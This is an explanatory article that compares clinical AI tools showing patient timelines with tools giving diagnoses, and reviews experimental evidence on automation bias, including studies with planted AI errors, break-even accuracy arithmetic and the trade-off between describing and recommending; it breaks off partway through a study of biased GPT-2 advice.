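# Clinical AI that gives clinicians a patient timeline instead of a diagnosis, and the risk of automation bias

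## What a patient timeline is and what automation bias is

A patient timeline shows events from a patient's medical record in time order: symptoms, tests, treatments and the diagnoses clinicians have recorded. AI software that builds one can link each entry to the note or result it came from, but leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. Many other clinical AI tools give a verdict on the patient, meaning a diagnosis, a risk score or a recommended action. Designers choose timelines mainly because of automation bias, the tendency to give machine output too much weight and to check it, or other evidence, too little.

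Older equipment such as laboratory analysers and heart monitors raised this worry less because it supplies data for the clinician to interpret. Current AI systems, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, supply interpretations, suggested diagnoses and risk estimates that go straight into the clinician's deliberation. A timeline is an attempt to have AI supply data instead, but it still involves some interpretation because someone or something has to choose which events to show from a very long record.

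### Why records are hard to read

The electronic health record stores a patient's notes, results, prescriptions and letters. Entries accumulate in the order people file them. A hospital clinic files its letter under that clinic, the laboratory files its results under the test, and the family doctor's note from the same week may be on a different computer system. As a result, there is no single page for an illness that involves all three.

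Kiiskinen, Fries and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA Architect*, describe a timeline system for tumor boards at Stanford, the meetings where specialists from several fields agree on a cancer patient's treatment. They say patient records are hard to use for clinical reasoning because hospitals organise them for documentation. When they split their chest cancer patients' records into individual items such as visits, notes, measurements and prescriptions, the median record had 3,608 items, and about a quarter had more than 11,000. They report that clinicians spend up to four hours a day reviewing charts. Each clinician takes 15 to 30 minutes to prepare one patient's case for a tumor board, and two clinicians who prepare the same case can produce noticeably different accounts of it.

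A patient timeline can also place events under the wrong date. Every note has a note date, the day someone wrote it, but the event date, the day the event happened to the patient, may be much earlier. If a clinic letter from June 2026 mentions a heart attack in 1998, the heart attack will appear under 2026 unless a person or a program corrects the date.

Large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text that can read notes and write summaries or answers, looked like an obvious remedy because they handle free text well, and doctors write much of a patient's story that way. On single documents, LLM summaries have sometimes matched or beaten those of medical experts. A whole record is harder because it may be too long for the model to process at once, and the model gets worse at working out the order of events as the input grows. It may also invent or omit details. One common workaround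 is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds the passages most similar to the question and gives only those to the model. But similarity in meaning has little to do with order in time, so a search for "back pain" will find the note about the back and may well miss a weight that a nurse recorded five months later.

Kiiskinen and colleagues therefore have their software build the timeline before anyone asks a question. If six notes mention the same operation, the software merges the mentions into one event, gives it an event date, and keeps the links back to the notes. Timeline displays of patient records are older than LLMs, but LLMs add a way to fill them from free text.

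### Automation bias and the two errors it leads to

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, define the term as the tendency to over-rely on automation. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, work with a definition that better explains the mechanism, in which the machine's cue becomes a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. Suppose a doctor used to look up every new drug for clashes with what the patient already takes. The hospital installs software that shows an alert when it detects a clash, and after some months the doctor looks a drug up only when an alert appears. On most days this shortcut gives the right answer sooner, but if the software misses a clash, the doctor will probably miss it too.

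The vocabulary for what happens on that day comes from aviation research. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA on automated aids like those in a cockpit, separates two kinds of error, and both carry over to the clinic:

- An omission error happens when a clinician misses something because the machine did not point it out. A doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient with a penicillin allergy. The only mention of the allergy is in an old letter that the software never processed, so no alert appears, and the doctor does not look.
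- A commission error happens when a clinician acts on machine output that is wrong. An alert warns that a medicine will harm the patient's kidneys. The medicine is in fact safe and the patient needs it, but the doctor strikes it off the list.

Definitions of "commission error" differ slightly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) limits the term to cases where clinicians follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. Skitka's definition also includes people who never looked for such information. The broader definition is more useful for judging a tool because the patient suffers the same harm either way.

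Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguish three ways a person can make the error. The person may skip the cross-check, may check and see the contradiction but side with the machine anyway, or may open the right information and fail to take it in, which the paper describes as looking but not seeing. The difference matters to a designer because a source link ought to help a doctor who would check if checking took two seconds, but will probably do much less for one who opens the note and misses the contradiction.

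The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A doctor who dismisses every alert fails at this too, because some of the alerts are correct. Experimenters test for appropriate reliance by deliberately showing clinicians wrong output.

Automation bias also matters for the safeguard people most often propose for medical AI, a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review the system's output or make the decision before the output affects a patient. For example, a program drafts the report on a chest X-ray, and a radiologist must look at the image and sign the report before it goes to the patient's doctor. The signature shows that a radiologist was involved, but it is poor evidence that they studied the image with an open mind, because they had already read the draft. Engineers have long used "human in the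 loop" in a more demanding sense, which Manzey and colleagues follow, to mean that the operator stays involved enough to keep track of the situation and take over by hand if the automation breaks down. A hospital can meet the formal requirement for review while falling well short of this level of involvement.

### The four stages of automation

How much a tool leaves to the clinician depends on which part of the work it takes over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offer the usual way of describing this. They start from the observation that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and they divide the work into four stages, any of which a machine can take on. With kidney disease as the example:

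1. **Acquiring information.** The software collects all of a patient's kidney tests, from three hospitals, on one screen.
2. **Analysing it.** The software calculates that kidney function has fallen by a third in a year.
3. **Selecting a decision.** The software displays "chronic kidney disease, refer to a specialist".
4. **Acting.** The software sends the referral.

A machine can do more or less of the work in each stage. A program that sends a referral unless the doctor cancels it within an hour automates more of the action stage than one that waits for the doctor to press a button.

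The 2026 scoping review *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* applies the model to establishing which medicines a newly admitted patient actually takes. Gathering the medication lists counts as acquiring information, finding where they disagree as analysis, and working out what to do about each disagreement as selecting a decision.

A patient timeline belongs to the first two stages, acquisition and analysis. Pulling events out of the record and sorting them is acquisition. Merging six mentions of an operation into one entry, working out when it took place, or subtracting one weight from another is analysis, because each produces information that nobody had written down in that form. A diagnosis belongs to the decision stage.

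Manzey and colleagues, who study the control of industrial-style processes, draw the line differently. They classify automated fault diagnosis as analysis and reserve the decision stage for choosing a repair. That seems reasonable in a control room, where finding the fault is a step toward fixing it. In a clinic, the diagnosis is often the question the doctor is there to answer, and it settles much of what follows, including which tests the doctor doesn't order. Anyone applying control-room findings to hospitals should check what "analysis" covered in the original experiment, since it may have included something a doctor would consider a decision.

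### An invented patient

The example patient used throughout is invented. The patient, aged 63, goes to a physiotherapy clinic in January with back pain. In March a diabetes clinic diagnoses new diabetes. In June a nurse at a blood pressure clinic notes that the patient has lost 7 kg. Each clinic deals with the problem it sees and files its own note.

Suppose the family doctor now opens the record with the help of an AI tool. A tool that gives verdicts might display this:

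> Type 2 diabetes; mechanical back pain.

("Mechanical" means that the pain comes from the muscles, joints or discs of the back itself.) A timeline tool, working from the same record, might display this:

| Event date | Event | Source link |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | New back pain; weight 82 kg | Physiotherapy note |
| 12 January | Recorded diagnosis: mechanical back pain | Physiotherapy note |
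| 9 March | HbA1c 61 mmol/mol (39 a year earlier) | Laboratory result |
| 16 March | Recorded diagnosis: type 2 diabetes | Diabetes clinic letter |
| 8 June | Weight 75 kg, 7 kg less than on 12 January | Blood pressure clinic note |

HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood glucose over the previous two to three months, and a result of 48 or more is in the diabetic range.

The verdict is easy to accept because both conditions are common, both have a standard treatment, and each fits the notes of the clinic that diagnosed it. A doctor who doubts it has to search the record without knowing what to look for, because the screen doesn't show the weight loss. If the verdict is wrong and the doctor continues with diabetes tablets and back exercises, that is a commission error. The same wrong verdict can also lead to an omission error, in which the doctor never thinks to check the weight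 because the tool didn't mention it.

The timeline offers no overall diagnosis to accept, so the doctor has to consider whether three new problems in five months are related. A pancreatic tumour could explain all three. The pancreas makes insulin and lies at the back of the abdomen, close to the spine, so a tumour there can cause diabetes and back pain. Weight loss is also a common sign.

The relevant English guidance is *Suspected cancer* (2015) from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), last updated on 15 April 2026. Under NICE's *Recommendations organised by site of cancer*, a doctor should consider an urgent CT scan for pancreatic cancer in anyone aged 60 or over who has weight loss and any of seven other features. This patient has two of the seven, back pain and new-onset diabetes, and either would be enough to qualify. The scan is "direct access", so the family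 doctor can order it without first sending the patient to a specialist. If CT is not available, an urgent ultrasound can be used instead.

On its own, neither the back pain nor the diabetes would lead to a pancreatic scan. For persistent back pain at 60 or over, NICE recommends blood tests for myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, and new diabetes counts towards the pancreatic scan only when there is weight loss as well. The weight loss could be enough by itself to prompt urgent investigation. NICE tells doctors to offer urgent investigation or referral to people aged 60 and over with an unexplained loss of more than 5% of their weight within six months, and to look for other symptoms that may show which cancer is most likely. This patient has lost about 8.5% in under five months, but somebody has to compare the June weight with the January one and not put the loss down to a new diet for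 the diabetes. The back pain and the diabetes make pancreatic cancer a more likely explanation for the weight loss.

None of this is a diagnosis of cancer. NICE uses "consider" for a weaker recommendation than "offer", and it states that its guideline is not mandatory and does not override a clinician's responsibility to decide what suits the individual patient. The patient may turn out to have just type 2 diabetes and a sore back, but the combination is a reason to find out quickly.

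The timeline helps only if it includes the June weight and the doctor either recognises the combination or is uneasy enough to look it up. A relevant event that is in the record but not in the timeline is a missing entry, which is the tool's fault, not the clinician's. Without the table's last line, the timeline shows new back pain and a raised blood test, each with a diagnosis beside it, and a busy reader will take this in much as they would the verdict. A doctor who trusts the remaining four lines and doesn't open the record makes an omission error, even though the tool never offered a diagnosis.

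## Measuring how often clinicians follow wrong AI output

Medical records usually don't reveal when a doctor has accepted a wrong AI diagnosis, because they show the final diagnosis but not what the doctor would have concluded alone. Researchers therefore study automation bias in experiments, using cases where they already know the right answer. Many of these experiments include planted errors, which are mistakes researchers deliberately add to the AI output to see whether clinicians catch them.

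The simplest approach is to report clinicians' accuracy when the AI output is right and when it is wrong. Interpreting the difference also requires a baseline, their accuracy without AI. Suppose doctors reach the right diagnosis in 85% of cases with correct output and 60% with wrong output. If their accuracy without AI would have been 80%, wrong output lowers it by 20 percentage points. If it would have been 62%, wrong output lowers it by only 2 points, and nearly all of the gap comes from correct output helping them. Some of the best-known experiments lack this baseline.

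Another approach is to record each clinician's judgement twice, first without the AI and then with it, and count how often clinicians change a correct judgement to a wrong one. Goddard and colleagues proposed this measure because it leaves out mistakes that clinicians would have made anyway.

Asking clinicians how much they trust the output is a poor substitute for either measure. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 short cases each, 11 of them with a wrong AI recommendation. After each case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right and won or lost points accordingly. They trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them (374 of 748). They also turned down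 112 of 680 correct ones, though that count includes 26 cases with no recorded decision. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot, and they could not reliably tell when it had helped or misled them.

### Early results on X-rays and mammograms

Gaube and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed physicians eight chest X-ray cases along with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy, and a substantial number of them, including radiologists, followed it repeatedly. The physicians reviewed the cases on a web page, their answers did not affect any patient's care, and the sample skewed towards less experienced physicians.

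Dratsch and colleagues (2023) studied the role of experience directly. By Sánchez's account, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

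| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Beginners did about as well as veterans when the suggestions were correct and much worse when the suggestions were wrong, though even the veterans then got more than half of the ratings wrong. These very large effects probably overstate what happens in a screening clinic, because the answers had no consequences and, as Sánchez points out, 12 errors in 40 is far more than the systems in clinical use make. The experiment shows that radiologists at every level are susceptible to wrong suggestions, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how many cancers its own radiologists would misjudge.

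Jabbour and colleagues (2023, JAMA) tested whether explanations of an AI model's output help clinicians spot bad reasoning. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to work out why patients were in acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw output from a deliberately biased model, and by 9.1 points when they also saw images highlighting the parts of the X-ray behind the model's answer. The small difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

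All of these experiments concern commission errors. For omission errors, Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers found a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many errors in the test set. Even so, its result is probably the closest to the main danger of a patient timeline, which is that it may omit an entry just as the AI left these cancers unmarked.

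### Physicians with training in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources.

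Twenty-two of the physicians saw ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, the researchers planted errors in three of the six cases. Three assessors, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses each physician considered, the evidence they gave for and against each, and the next steps they proposed. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the partly wrong set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Scores for the physicians' first-choice diagnosis were 90.5% and 76.1%, respectively.

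These averages understate what a single wrong recommendation did, because half of the cases in the second group had correct ones. The effect per wrong case is not among the published results, but it is possible to infer it roughly. Assume that the second group did as well as the first on the three unaltered cases, scoring 84.9%. Their average on the three altered cases, x, must then satisfy:

(84.9 + x) / 2 = 73.3

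That gives x = 61.7%, a fall of about 23 points on each case with a wrong recommendation, or 28 points using the adjusted difference. The assumption could fail if an obvious mistake in one case made some physicians distrust the correct recommendations too. Part of the loss would then have occurred in the unaltered cases, and the fall per altered case would be smaller. The altered cases may also have been harder or easier than the rest.

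The loss was probably larger among physicians who read the wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, the 23-point average fall implies a fall of about 33 points among those who consulted it.

The trial can't show whether training helped because, as Sánchez notes, it had no untrained group. The physicians might have done even worse without the course. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians given faulty advice did worse than they would have alone. A newer model would make fewer mistakes of its own, but the researchers planted the errors in this trial to see how doctors respond to them, so the model's age matters less than it might seem. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues,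 2026) reports a later trial, with 72 physicians, that tests warning signals as a remedy.

### Overturned judgements in pathology

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) recorded judgements before and after advice from a working AI system, whose errors were not planted. The 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this number because some genetic tests are unreliable on samples with too few tumour cells, and direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25%. The participants estimated 20 images on their own and, after a two-week break, the same 20 with the AI's estimate shown. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%.

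The experts made 560 estimates with AI. In 67 of them, the expert switched sides to agree with the AI, which corrected a mistake 29 times and created one 38 times. The paper reports those 38 cases, 7% of the 560, as its rate of automation bias. Goddard and colleagues found rates of 6% to 11% in other specialties.

The AI still improved the estimates on average. The typical error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12, and somewhat more when the experts were under time pressure. But the switches across the 25% line did slightly more harm than good. Which result matters more depends on whether the laboratory needs the percentage itself or only a yes or no for the sequencing test.

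The 7% is the share of all estimates in which an expert abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice. Those estimates include many in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, so the 7% is not the chance that an expert gives in to wrong advice. That chance is the share of overturned judgements among cases where the expert was right and the AI was wrong. If there were, say, 200 such cases among the 560, it would be 19%.

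Another reader study, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, shows that the two figures can differ widely. Clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, and AI support helped them correct 384 initial mistakes. In 46 assessments, they changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. In 33 of those, the AI had agreed with the correct diagnosis, so the change doesn't fit automation bias. In the other 13, the AI contradicted the correct diagnosis and the clinician ended up wrong.

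Thirteen in 1,300 is 1%. That figure is correct, and a vendor would presumably prefer to quote it, but the chance of a clinician giving in depends on how many times the AI contradicted a correct clinician. The study also counts 33 assessments (a different 33) in which clinicians rejected the AI's answer and finished with the right diagnosis. The AI therefore contradicted a clinician who started out right at most 13 + 33 = 46 times, and clinicians gave up the right answer in at least 28% of those cases.

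The 33 changes away from a correct AI answer also raise a doubt about the pathology result, because people asked the same hard question twice do not always give the same answer. Without AI, a pathologist might estimate 27% and then 23% two weeks later, which would count as crossing the line. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that estimated twice without AI, so some of the 38 overturned judgements and some of the 29 corrections may be ordinary inconsistency.

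Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Experts abandoned a correct judgement equally often with and without it, 19 times in 280 in each condition. In those cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The researchers take this to mean that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But there were only 19 cases in each group, and the estimates varied so widely within each that the eight-point difference could well be due to chance.

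There is better evidence in how far the experts moved towards the AI across all the images. The researchers measured this as:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

Here "first" is the expert's unaided estimate, "AI" is the AI's estimate, and "final" is the expert's estimate after seeing the AI's. A score of 0 means that the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means that the expert adopted its number. Someone who first says 20%, sees 40% from the AI and settles on 30% scores 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. For the overturned judgements alone, the earlier report, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), gives 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it.

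Moving halfway towards advice is sensible if the two estimates are independent and about equally good. But the experts also moved towards the AI when its estimate was worse than their own, though less far. Experts with more years in the field moved less.

### Whether doctors learn from outcomes

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments with 223 physicians in total to test whether doctors notice a faulty tool over time by seeing what happens to their patients.

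Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided, one patient at a time, whether to give a drug that was still under development. Half of the patients had an AI label saying they were highly sensitive to the drug, and half had one saying their sensitivity was low. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked no better in one group than in the other. After each decision, the physician immediately saw whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

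| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

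In the first experiment, the physicians withheld an effective drug from 44% of the patients labeled "low sensitivity". In the second, they concluded that an ineffective drug worked, and that it worked better in the patients the AI had picked out.

Part of the explanation seems to be that the label affected what evidence the physicians gathered. In the first experiment they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, which gave them very little to compare the treated ones with. The same thing can happen in a clinic. If the family doctor of the invented patient with back pain accepts "mechanical back pain" and orders no scan, there will be no scan to show whether that diagnosis is wrong. But a lack of comparisons can't be the full explanation. In the second experiment the physicians treated about 11 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients and left 19 untreated, and they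 still rated the drug 47 out of 100 even though recovery was equally likely in both groups.

The set-up was artificial, and the physicians arguably behaved reasonably. They knew nothing about the disease, had no patient history, and had no particular reason to think the AI was unreliable. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have good grounds not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that this might explain the treatment decisions. It is a weaker defence of the final ratings, because by then each physician had seen 60 outcomes and was asked about the drug, not the AI.

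### How accurate the AI has to be

None of this proves that clinicians are better off without verdicts. Correct output helps them, and if the AI is right often enough, the help outweighs the harm. A simple formula makes the trade-off explicit:

accuracy with AI = p × r + (1 − p) × w

Here p is the share of outputs that are correct, r is the clinicians' accuracy when the output is right, and w is their accuracy when it is wrong. The AI stops helping when this equals u, their accuracy without AI. Solving for p gives the break-even point:

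p × r + (1 − p) × w = u

p × (r − w) = u − w

p = (u − w) / (r − w)

In an invented example, clinicians are right 75% of the time without AI (u), 88% when the AI's output is correct (r) and 45% when it is wrong (w). The break-even point is 30/43, so the AI must be right more than about 70% of the time to improve their accuracy. Each correct output adds 13 points to their accuracy and each wrong one takes away 30, so it takes more than two correct outputs to make up for a wrong one. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the clinicians reach 83.7%. With one that is right 60% of the time, they drop to 70.8% and would do better without it.

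A clinician who follows the AI blindly has an r of 100% and a w of 0%, so the formula gives p = u. Following the AI blindly therefore improves accuracy, on average, whenever the AI is more accurate than the clinician. This is a serious problem for defending timelines on the grounds of automation bias alone, because the argument gets weaker as AI diagnosis improves.

However, w probably isn't fixed, because people tend to check a tool less once it has proved reliable. This is why Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions. If w fell from 45% to 20%, about the level of the inexperienced radiologists, the break-even point would rise from 70% to 81%. A better AI can still be worth having. Suppose an upgrade raises p from 80% to 95%, but clinicians trust the AI more as a result and w drops from 45% to 20%. Their overall accuracy still rises from 79.4% to 84.6%, although they catch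 a much smaller share of the AI's errors.

Clinicians can also lose accuracy by ignoring correct advice, which lowers r. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examining Barrett's oesophagus, a precancerous change in the lining of the gullet, disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. In the invented example, raising r from 88% to 95% would lower the break-even point from 70% to 60%. Making clinicians distrust all AI output may therefore do as much damage as making them trust it too readily.

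A weakness of the formula is that it uses a single value of u, as if clinicians were equally good at the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong. If the AI mostly fails on cases that clinicians also find hard, wrong output does less harm because they have less accuracy to lose. If unaided clinicians get 80% of the cases the AI gets right and 60% of the cases it gets wrong, a correct output raises their accuracy by 8 points, a wrong one lowers it by 15, and the break-even point is 15/23, or 65%. If the AI fails on cases that clinicians would have found easy, the break-even point moves the other way.

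The measure also gives every mistake the same weight, whether the clinician misses a pancreatic tumour or a sprained back. A hospital could weight cases by the harm a mistake would do, but it would first have to choose the weights.

A product's p can change with the model and the kind of data it uses. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on a radiology experiment in which GPT-5 was right 76% of the time when it worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images. The older GPT-4o, which worked from the images themselves, was right 27% of the time. A buyer needs to know p for the model and the kind of data the hospital will use.

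The same arithmetic applies to patient timelines. The share of correct outputs becomes the share of timelines that contain every event the case depends on, and w becomes doctors' accuracy when a timeline is missing any of those events. None of the experiments described here measured either number.

### Whether machines mislead more than people do

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, so results like these may have little to do with machines. Their objection applies to the trial of trained physicians. Both groups got their advice from ChatGPT, but only one group's advice contained errors, so the trial measured how bad advice affects diagnosis. A colleague's mistaken note or an out-of-date textbook might have had the same effect.

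Some evidence suggests that wrong advice misleads people even when they don't think it comes from an AI. In the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, human experts wrote all of the advice, but the physicians were told that some of it came from an AI. Wrong advice was about as harmful whichever source they were told it came from. Vinas and colleagues had also run an earlier version of their drug experiment with members of the public. They didn't describe the labels as the work of an AI, and they found the same pattern.

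Neither result is fully conclusive. Changing the label while keeping the advice the same tests only whether doctors defer to advice because they believe an AI gave it. Sánchez suggests that an LLM's fluent, confident prose may itself make people trust it too much, but this is untested. Even if AI advice is no more persuasive than a colleague's, a hospital can show it to every doctor for every patient, so the same mistake can spread much further.

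The missing control group is one that receives the same wrong advice, word for word and on the same cases, but believes that it comes from a human colleague. The trial would also need groups that receive correct advice under each label, because the result of interest is a difference between two differences:

(accuracy with right AI advice − accuracy with wrong AI advice) − (accuracy with right human advice − accuracy with wrong human advice)

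A result close to zero would mean that the AI label adds nothing to the harm, while a clearly positive one would mean that doctors are worse at resisting errors when they think a machine made them. Adding a group that receives no advice would show how far wrong advice from either source lowers doctors' performance below their unaided level. The trial would have to be large, because comparing two differences takes roughly four times as many participants as detecting one difference of the same size. To test the effect of fluent prose as well, the researchers would need advice that real colleagues had written in their own words.

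The answer matters for timeline design because a timeline still shows diagnoses people have recorded. If Zwaan and colleagues are right, the physiotherapy clinic's diagnosis of "mechanical back pain" could mislead the invented patient's family doctor as much as the same words from an AI.

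## Choosing what the tool may say: recorded facts, flags or diagnoses

A designer has to decide which kinds of output the tool may show, and there are several between a bare list of events and a diagnosis. The usual argument for staying close to the list is that describing a patient is safer than recommending something, because a doctor who reads a wrong description still has to work out what follows from it and may notice the mistake while doing so. Researchers have tested versions of this claim on pilots, clinicians and members of the public, but the descriptions they tested were often closer to a diagnosis than to a timeline.

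### From a list of events to an order

Software that has read the record of the invented patient with back pain, new diabetes and weight loss could show any of the following:

| Output | What the screen might show |
|---|---|
| List of events | 12 January: weight 82 kg. 8 June: weight 75 kg. |
| Trend | Weight down 7 kg (8.5%) in 21 weeks |
| Flag | Weight loss: please review |
| Ranked possibilities | 1. Type 2 diabetes and a change of diet. 2. Pancreatic cancer. 3. Overactive thyroid. |
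| Single diagnosis | Suspected pancreatic cancer |
| Order | Request urgent CT scan of the pancreas |

In the four-stage model of automation, the list and the trend belong to the stages of acquiring and analysing information, while the ranked possibilities, the diagnosis and the order belong to the decision stage. Flags can belong to either group.

A mistake in the list is a wrong fact that a doctor can check by opening one note. A trend also involves a subtraction, which is just as easy to check, but someone has to choose the starting date. For a patient who weighed 76 kg last autumn, 82 kg in January and 75 kg now, "down 7 kg since January" is correct but gives the wrong impression, because the patient has lost only 1 kg since autumn.

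A flag needs a threshold. This patient's weight loss would trigger a flag at NICE's threshold of 5% in six months, but not at 10%, which a designer might choose to spare doctors unnecessary alerts. With the higher threshold, a doctor used to the flags might take the absence of one to mean the patient's weight was fine.

There are also two kinds of "flag". Some compare a measurement with a published limit, as in the weight example. Others report a model's own estimate, such as "risk of cancer". These are risk scores reduced to yes or no, so they are verdicts even though the screen doesn't recommend anything.

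A ranked list of diagnoses is still a judgement about the patient, even though it leaves the choice open in a way that a single diagnosis doesn't. A doctor may also not think of a condition that isn't on the list.

People draw the line between describing and recommending in different places. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper about whether people still own decisions that AI has contributed to, defines descriptive support as evidence that doesn't refer to a course of action. Its examples include software that identifies diseases in medical images. By that definition, "suspected pancreatic cancer" is a description and only the scan request is a recommendation. This definition of description is too broad for a clinic, because much of the treatment follows from the diagnosis.

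The paper also argues that descriptive systems aren't neutral, because they can favour goals that the person making the decision doesn't share. This applies to timelines too, even if every entry is accurate. A designer who mainly wants to catch cancers early will include every small weight change, while one who mainly wants to avoid needless scans will leave most of them out.

### Pilots with a faulty icing display

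Sarter and Schroeder (2001) used a flight simulator to compare describing a problem with giving instructions. Each of 27 pilots flew 20 approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft, changing how it handled. Nine pilots had no decision aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that gave instructions for dealing with it. The aid was sometimes wrong. Sarter and Schroeder also varied how familiar the icing condition was, when it began and whether the pilot was using the autopilot.

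Both displays helped the pilots handle the ice when the information was correct, but when it was wrong, the pilots performed worse than those with no aid. The drop was particularly large with the command display and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

This is probably the best evidence that describing is safer than recommending, because the experiment included pilots who flew unaided as well as pilots who received wrong information in each form. But each group had only nine pilots, and a pilot on approach has little time to question an instruction. A family doctor reading a record usually has more time and can order a test before deciding.

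The larger difficulty is that the status display was more like "this patient has diabetes" than a list of blood results, because the icing system interpreted the aircraft's condition and could get it wrong. The command display was more like "start this drug". Read that way, the experiment compared a diagnosis with an order, and it supports a tool that stops at the diagnosis over one that goes on to the treatment. It seems reasonable to expect that showing only the underlying facts would help further, but the experiment didn't test that. It also gives a reason for caution, since pilots who were given wrong information did worse than unaided pilots even when the display only described the aircraft's condition.

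Doctors see many patients with back pain or diabetes but very few with pancreatic tumours. If the finding about unfamiliar conditions carries over to diagnosis, wrong output will do the most harm in rare cases, where doctors have the least experience to check it against.

### The same advice as a recommendation or a flag

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, changed only the wording of the AI's advice. They recruited 438 clinicians from US and Canadian hospitals and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. Participants were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

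The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion. They also trained one version of the language model GPT-2 to favour calling the police much more often when the man was African-American or Muslim, and used an unbiased version for comparison. Some participants saw the model's output as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), and others saw it as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). When the model favoured sending medical help, the second group saw no flag. Another group had no AI.

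The main measure of the AI's influence was an odds ratio, which is the odds of calling the police when the AI favoured it divided by the odds when it didn't. A ratio of 1 means the AI had no influence.

| What the clinicians saw | Odds ratio for calling the police (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Recommendation, unbiased model | 2.74 (1.76 to 4.25) |
| Recommendation, biased model | 2.82 (1.81 to 4.40) |
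| Flag, unbiased model | 1.57 (1.04 to 2.38) |
| Flag, biased model | 0.87 (0.57 to 1.33) |

Suppose clinicians call the police in 30% of cases when the AI doesn't favour it. An odds ratio of 2.82 would raise that to about 55%, and 1.57 to about 40%. A ratio of 0.87 would put it at about 27%, which is practically no change.

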